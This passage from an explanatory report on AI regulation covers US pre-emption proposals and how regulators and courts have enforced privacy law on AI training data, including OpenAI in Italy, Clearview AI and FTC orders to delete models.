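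If Congress had passed that wording, California's AB 2013 would have been the law in this comparison most likely to be overridden, because it applies specifically to AI developers. California's risk assessment for training could have been argued either way, since it covers training certain tools but is part of a general privacy law. Colorado's duties for employers would probably have survived because they concern the use of a tool.

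After criticism, Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft into the FRONTIER Act. According to comments collected by Capitol Releases, even some supporters of the new bill worried that it might pre-empt state laws before their federal replacements were ready. By early December, Trahan had revised the bill again. Transformer reported that neither this version nor the other two main proposals on advanced AI in Congress would override stronger state laws.

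A Senate draft from September took the opposite approach. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of these proposals had become law by December 2026.

A federal privacy law could change more of the rules described here than any of these AI bills. The last two major attempts, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, would have replaced most state privacy laws. Both failed, partly because Californians feared losing their state's stronger protections. The GDPR and the AI Act would still apply to American companies within their scope.

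### One national rule or state rules?

Supporters of a single national rule argue that conflicting state laws slow American companies down and help China. In a letter to the Commerce Department from Rep. Gabe Evans's office, House members call for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and say that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. According to S&P Global, they also complain that a law as broad as New York's RAISE Act makes one state a "de facto national regulator". States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before.

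The invented company has to explain one definition of ADMT to its customers in California and another to those in Colorado. A single national definition would be cheaper to follow and easier for applicants to understand.

Opponents reply that Congress has no comparable rules to replace the state ones. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes how states kept legislating in the first half of 2026 while Congress stalled. Many had learned from earlier failures and passed narrower laws, for example on chatbots for children or AI at work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly concludes that, for the most advanced models, the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that resemble what the industry already does became law. If so, the state laws are less chaotic than their number suggests, and Congress could use them as a model.

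In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal proposal on advanced AI up to that point, but thinks its sweeping pre-emption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. His objection is also convincing for hiring tools. A federal law on catastrophic risks would not help a nurse whose experience a CV tool misreads, so it shouldn't override the state laws that do.

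Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, as it did for medical privacy. That would protect people everywhere, but companies wouldn't get the uniformity they want because they would still have to follow stricter states' rules. In September 2026, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced that 26 attorneys general from both parties, who enforce the state laws, had asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). WilmerHale reports that at the end of that month, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump and backed a federal approach based largely on self-regulation. A single national rule of that kind would give companies uniformity but leave the attorneys general with little to enforce.

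## What have regulators and courts done about training data so far?

Regulators and courts have issued few public decisions on training data, and several of the most prominent have been overturned or ignored. An Italian court annulled the only EU fine over ChatGPT's launch, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI has ignored its EU fines. In the US, an appeals court threw out the settlement meant to compensate people in Clearview's database. Authorities have achieved more by negotiating with companies or making them delete small models.

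| Case | Data | Rule | Result | What happened to the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy | Web pages, licensed data, users' chats | GDPR: proof of a legal ground, transparency | €15 million fine, annulled in 2026 | Still in use |
| X's Grok, Ireland | EU users' public posts | GDPR | Promise to stop using certain posts | Still in use |
| Clearview, EU | Scraped photos of faces | GDPR: no legal ground | About €96 million in fines, none paid by April 2025 | Still in use outside the EU |
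| Clearview, Illinois | Scraped photos of faces | State biometric law: no consent | Limits on customers; class settlement thrown out in 2026 | Still in use |
| Everalbum, US | App users' photos | Federal ban on deceptive practices | Deletion of photos and models | App closed; company continued with a new model |
| WW/Kurbo, US | Data from a diet app for children | Federal children's privacy law | $1.5 million penalty, deletion of data and models | Company had to destroy the models |
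| Rite Aid, US | Shoppers' faces | Federal ban on unfair practices | Deletion, five-year ban on facial recognition | Chain had stopped using it in 2020 |

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, four months after its launch. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ChatGPT then returned to Italy while the investigation continued.

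OpenAI told the authority that over 99% of the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The company said it couldn't exclude all personal information in advance because a model needs some of it to learn how language works.

The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million. The authority found that OpenAI couldn't prove it had chosen any legal ground before it began training. The first draft of the company's impact assessment dated from February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and its analysis of legitimate interest was undated. The authority did not hold that legitimate interest is an unsuitable ground for training.

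OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and hadn't expected so many people to use it. It argued that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had started using ChatGPT as a service. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it processes personal data, whether or not the product later succeeds.

The fine had three parts. The largest, €9 million, covered the missing legal ground, poor transparency and the lack of age checks. Another €5.68 million was for not properly running an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023, and €320,000 was for not reporting a data breach to the Garante. At least 40% of the fine was therefore unrelated to training. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign in the Italian media, but did not order OpenAI to delete its models or training data.

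On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The court annulled it because of the one-stop shop, which gives one lead authority responsibility for a company's cross-border cases. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was pending, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new subsidiary in Dublin. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish authority.

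The Garante had sent Ireland only the violations it considered ongoing, including inaccurate answers about people, and kept those it considered finished. The court rejected this division. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The opinion says such changes "mainly" concern ongoing violations, which the court took to mean they can also concern finished ones. It also reasoned that an authority's competence can't depend on how it classifies the violation, because a court would then have to examine the merits before it knew who could hear the case.

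The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations against OpenAI. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can. They argue that Ireland's competence comes from OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary, and that the conduct ended before Ireland recognised that subsidiary. If they are right, no authority can now punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT.

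Christakis and Monga apply the same reasoning to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It has no EU establishment, so about a dozen EU authorities are investigating it. If it opened one a month before an authority decided, they argue, all the pending cases would have to move to a single lead authority. The authorities' interim measures are less likely to be affected, since the GDPR allows urgent action outside the one-stop shop. The Garante restricted DeepSeek's use of Italian users' data in early 2025 (Garante, 2026), and the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in place in March 2026.

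The gap the critics describe is real, but using it to escape enforcement is risky. A company that opens an office in Dublin gives the Irish authority power over its later conduct and gives tax collectors assets they can seize. The move mostly helps a company whose worst conduct is already in the past. The critics want the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question. There seems to be no public report that the Garante has appealed.

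The Garante has fined one other maker of a generative chatbot, Luka, whose app Replika simulates a friend or partner. It fined the company €5 million in 2025, again partly because Luka had not identified a legal ground in time. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the underlying model.

### Ireland: promises instead of fines

In July 2024, users of X noticed a setting, on by default, that let the company use their public posts to train the chatbot Grok. In August, the Irish data protection authority, which supervises X in the EU, went to the High Court in Dublin under a national provision for urgent cases. X agreed to stop using the EU posts it had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The authority dropped the case in September, when X made the promise permanent. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against an AI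 system before.

The promise protected only the posts from those three months, and Grok remained available. It left open whether X may train on its users' posts at all, and in April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into that question. The authority had published no decision by March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum reviewed the record.

The authority dealt with Meta in a similar way. In June 2024, at the authority's request, Meta paused its plan to train on EU users' public posts. In May 2025 Meta won the interim case in Cologne and then began training, with clearer notices, an easier objection form and filters on the model's output. The pause helped Meta's users more than a fine several years later would have. But a negotiated change binds only one company and doesn't show others what the law requires.

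The AI Office has had little time to act on summaries of training data. It has been able to impose fines for only four months, and older models don't need a summary until August 2027. An investigation opened in the autumn would be unlikely to have reached a decision by December.

### Clearview: fines it hasn't paid

Clearview AI scrapes photos from websites and social networks. Its software converts each face into a string of numbers, so a police officer can upload a photo and find others of the same person. The product is mainly a search index, so the rulings against Clearview are more about scraping and biometric data than about training. They still matter for AI developers because the cases raised the question of whether a company may take personal data from public web pages without asking.

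EU authorities have fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million. The company had no legal ground for processing the photos, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't obeyed the first decision (Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI*). The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and issued four orders that carry further penalties if Clearview ignores them, the EDPB reports.

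By April 2025, Clearview had paid none of it, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom and its Italian partner IrpiMedia. Greece's consulate in New York tried to serve the Greek decision, but nobody from Clearview came to receive it. The company has no office or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European administrative fine.

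Clearview says that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no premises or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive also said that the company couldn't delete French residents' data because it couldn't tell from a photo where someone lives or what citizenship they hold. Clearview created that problem itself, and it is hardly a good reason to keep everyone's data.

Authorities have looked for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned of heavy fines for organisations that work with it. The authority has also examined whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes. Clearview's managers could then face prosecution if they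 travelled to Europe.

Clearview has fought only the British fine in court. The British data protection authority, the ICO, fined the company £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). A lower tribunal overturned the decision because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces and similar bodies. The Upper Tribunal largely sided with the ICO in October 2025, but in December it allowed Clearview to appeal.

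The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the campaign group Privacy International argues that working for foreign police doesn't exempt a company from UK law. Clearview denies that its software monitors people's behaviour, which is one of the conditions that bring a foreign company under the British law and the GDPR. It also says that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

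Companies with EU offices can also delay payment. The Irish authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but has received barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only once a court confirms them, and large companies usually appeal. If they lose, the state can collect from a business with bank accounts and staff in Dublin, whereas Clearview has no assets in Greece for the state to collect.

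### Illinois: consent for every face

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye. Before a company collects such data, it must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. It may not sell the data. It must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met or within three years of the company's last contact with the person, whichever comes first.

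The law can cover the face template that software computes from a photo, though it doesn't treat the photo itself as biometric data. It has no general exemption for photos that people have made public, so scrapers would need written consent from people they have never met, which they can't get in practice.

In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can claim the fixed sums of $1,000 or $5,000 under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In 2023 it ruled that every scan counts as a new violation, so an employee who clocked in by fingerprint twice a day could in theory claim for about 500 violations a year. In 2024 the legislature limited claims to one payment per person.

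Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over the software that suggested names for faces in users' photos. In November 2021 it said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people, but it kept the software it had developed to recognise faces.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the same law in 2020. Clearview argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech lets it analyse public photos, but the judge refused to dismiss the case. Under a 2022 settlement, the company stopped selling access to its face database to most private businesses in the US and, for five years, to all police and state bodies in Illinois. It didn't have to delete the database, but the settlement has still restricted Clearview more than the €95.7 million in European fines has.

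A separate class action sought money for the people in the database. Clearview couldn't afford to pay them all, so the parties agreed that the class would receive a 23% stake in the company, worth $51.75 million at a valuation of $225 million. More than 20 attorneys general objected, in part because the deal would have let Clearview carry on as before and tied the victims' compensation to its success.

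A judge approved a settlement over Clearview's use of biometric data in March 2025. According to Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*, a federal appeals panel threw it out in July 2026. The panel thought the settlement served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large fee, and found that they hadn't represented everyone in the class. The people in the database have therefore still not been compensated.

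The Illinois law has a geographical limit. IBM had published a dataset of about a million Flickr photos, with measurements of the faces, to help researchers make facial recognition fairer. Two Illinois residents who appeared in the dataset sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading it. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies because they had obtained and handled the dataset outside Illinois. Developers train few models in Illinois, so the same reasoning could defeat many claims about training data, even where a company had no consent.

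### Federal orders to delete models

The FTC has no general privacy law to enforce, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and enforces a law on children's data. From 2019 it used these powers to make companies delete algorithms built on data they shouldn't have had or kept. This is meant to stop companies from profiting from such data after they have deleted the files.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of telling users that facial recognition would stay off unless they turned it on, when most users had it on by default and couldn't turn it off. Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop facial recognition, which it then sold to other businesses. In 2021 it agreed to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face templates it had made without consent and all the models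 it had developed with users' photos. The company had already closed the app and changed its name to Paravision. It said its latest model contained none of the users' data, so it could delete the older models and stay in business.

In March 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its diet app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million, deleted the data and had to destroy any models it had built from it.

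The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was more about using facial recognition than training it. From 2012 to 2020, hundreds of its shops used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff followed or accused innocent customers after false matches. In December 2023 Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on the technology. It also had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and tell outside companies that held such images or models to delete them too.

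All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC can force an unwilling company to delete a model. The models were also small and specialised. An order to delete a large language model because its training data included some unlawful web pages would destroy far more lawful work, and its maker would have strong reason to fight it in court.

The FTC has since brought more cases about training data, but with milder remedies. In December 2024 it accused the software company IntelliVision of claiming to have trained its facial recognition software on millions of faces when it had used images of only about 100,000 people. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of giving an outside company nearly 3 million users' photos in 2014 despite its privacy promises. The settlement bars OkCupid from misleading users about its data practices but includes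 no fine.

### Enforcement under the state privacy laws

The best-known cases under the general state privacy laws concern advertising, opt-outs and data brokers. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a typical one, in which a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and promised to honour requests made through California's deletion platform.

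Three larger cases used rules that could also apply to AI training:

- In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay California $1.55 million. Among other things, it had shared the titles of articles people read, some of which suggested a diagnosis, with advertisers. The attorney general relied partly on the rule that a business may use data only for purposes people would expect, which is also the rule that limits training on old data.
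- In September 2025 the farm supplies chain Tractor Supply agreed to pay California's privacy agency $1.35 million. One of its violations was failing to tell job applicants about their privacy rights. An employer that gives CVs to a software company without proper notice could face the same charge.
- In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, which had allegedly collected the movements of some 45 million people through software hidden in phone apps. Arity used the data to build a database of driving behaviour that insurers could consult.

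Texas has also addressed training data indirectly, using its older law against deceptive trade practices rather than its privacy law. In 2024 Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records, settled the attorney general's claims that it had exaggerated the software's accuracy. As part of the settlement, it promised to tell hospitals what type of data it had used to train its products.

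### New duties, hidden training or narrow laws?

This record may be thin because the duties are too new, because outsiders can't see how companies train their models, or because the laws don't cover most training. Each problem would need a different remedy.

There are few cases about California's training documentation and the EU's training summaries because those duties are new. That explains little about the GDPR, which had applied for more than four years when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, or about the Illinois law, which is ten years older than the GDPR. Even the fastest major case took 19 months, from the Garante's temporary ban to its fine.

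Companies attract attention when outsiders learn what they are doing. Meta announced its plan, X's users could see the setting in their accounts, and journalists revealed what Clearview and Everalbum were doing. When a developer buys a dataset without publicity, people don't complain because they don't know about it.

A lawsuit against LinkedIn shows how hard it is for users to find out on their own whether a company has trained AI on their data. In January 2025, after LinkedIn had changed its privacy policy, a customer sued the company for allegedly using private messages to train AI. He dropped the case nine days later, when LinkedIn showed his lawyers evidence that it hadn't used the messages. He had to sue to learn this, and users would have had just as much trouble finding out if LinkedIn had used the messages.

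Copyright cases confirm that much of the evidence about training data exists and that courts can obtain it. Authors who sued Anthropic learned during the case that it had downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate libraries. The company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book covered, and to destroy the pirated files, though not its models. Copyright holders had an advantage over people whose personal data is in a training set because they could sue under a federal law with statutory damages and could look for their own books in known collections.

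The general US state privacy laws have led to little action on training data, probably because the laws themselves are limited. Most of them exempt public information and job applicants, and those exemptions would still apply if an attorney general knew every page in a training set. More transparency wouldn't help without broader laws. The ruling for Microsoft and Amazon also suggests that the limits of the law were the obstacle, because nobody disputed that the companies had downloaded the photos.

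In the EU's two best-known cases, Italy lost to OpenAI because of a dispute about which authority was competent, and nobody could collect the fines on Clearview. This happened even though the GDPR was years old, and the authorities knew what both companies had done and were confident that the law applied. Clearer rules on legitimate interest, a subject of long negotiation in Brussels, would have changed neither result. A rule on which authority handles conduct from before a company had an EU office would have helped in the first case, and an agreement with the US on collecting fines would have helped in the second.

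### Does existing law deter enough?

Parts of the AI industry think existing laws are sufficient. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI, including under existing consumer protection and civil rights laws, instead of regulating how companies develop models. Having few penalties can support this view, since a law that deters companies well leaves few violations to punish. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the Italian ban, and Meta delayed its training by almost a year without paying anything.

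Critics reply that such changes depend on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the authorities. Noyb says that Clearview "simply ignores" the authorities. The company's database has grown from about 3 billion photos in 2020 to more than 60 billion, according to noyb's 2025 figure, so the EU's fines haven't deterred it from scraping. The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that negotiations can improve what one company does, but only formal decisions set precedents that clarify the rules for other companies.

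The critics are right about companies with no presence in the EU. The industry's argument is stronger for companies that need European customers, because a ban immediately costs them sales. Penalties are rare, but that doesn't prove that these companies comply, because outsiders see little of how they train their models.

The company with the CV tool has its headquarters in the EU, so it couldn't ignore a fine. Whether the law deters it depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose it could replace its 500,000 scraped profiles with licensed ones for €1 each, or €500,000. If it sees a 2% chance of a €5 million fine, the expected cost is €100,000, and scraping looks cheaper. If the authority would also make it delete the model, at a loss of €50 million in sales, the expected cost rises to €1.1 million and licensing becomes cheaper.
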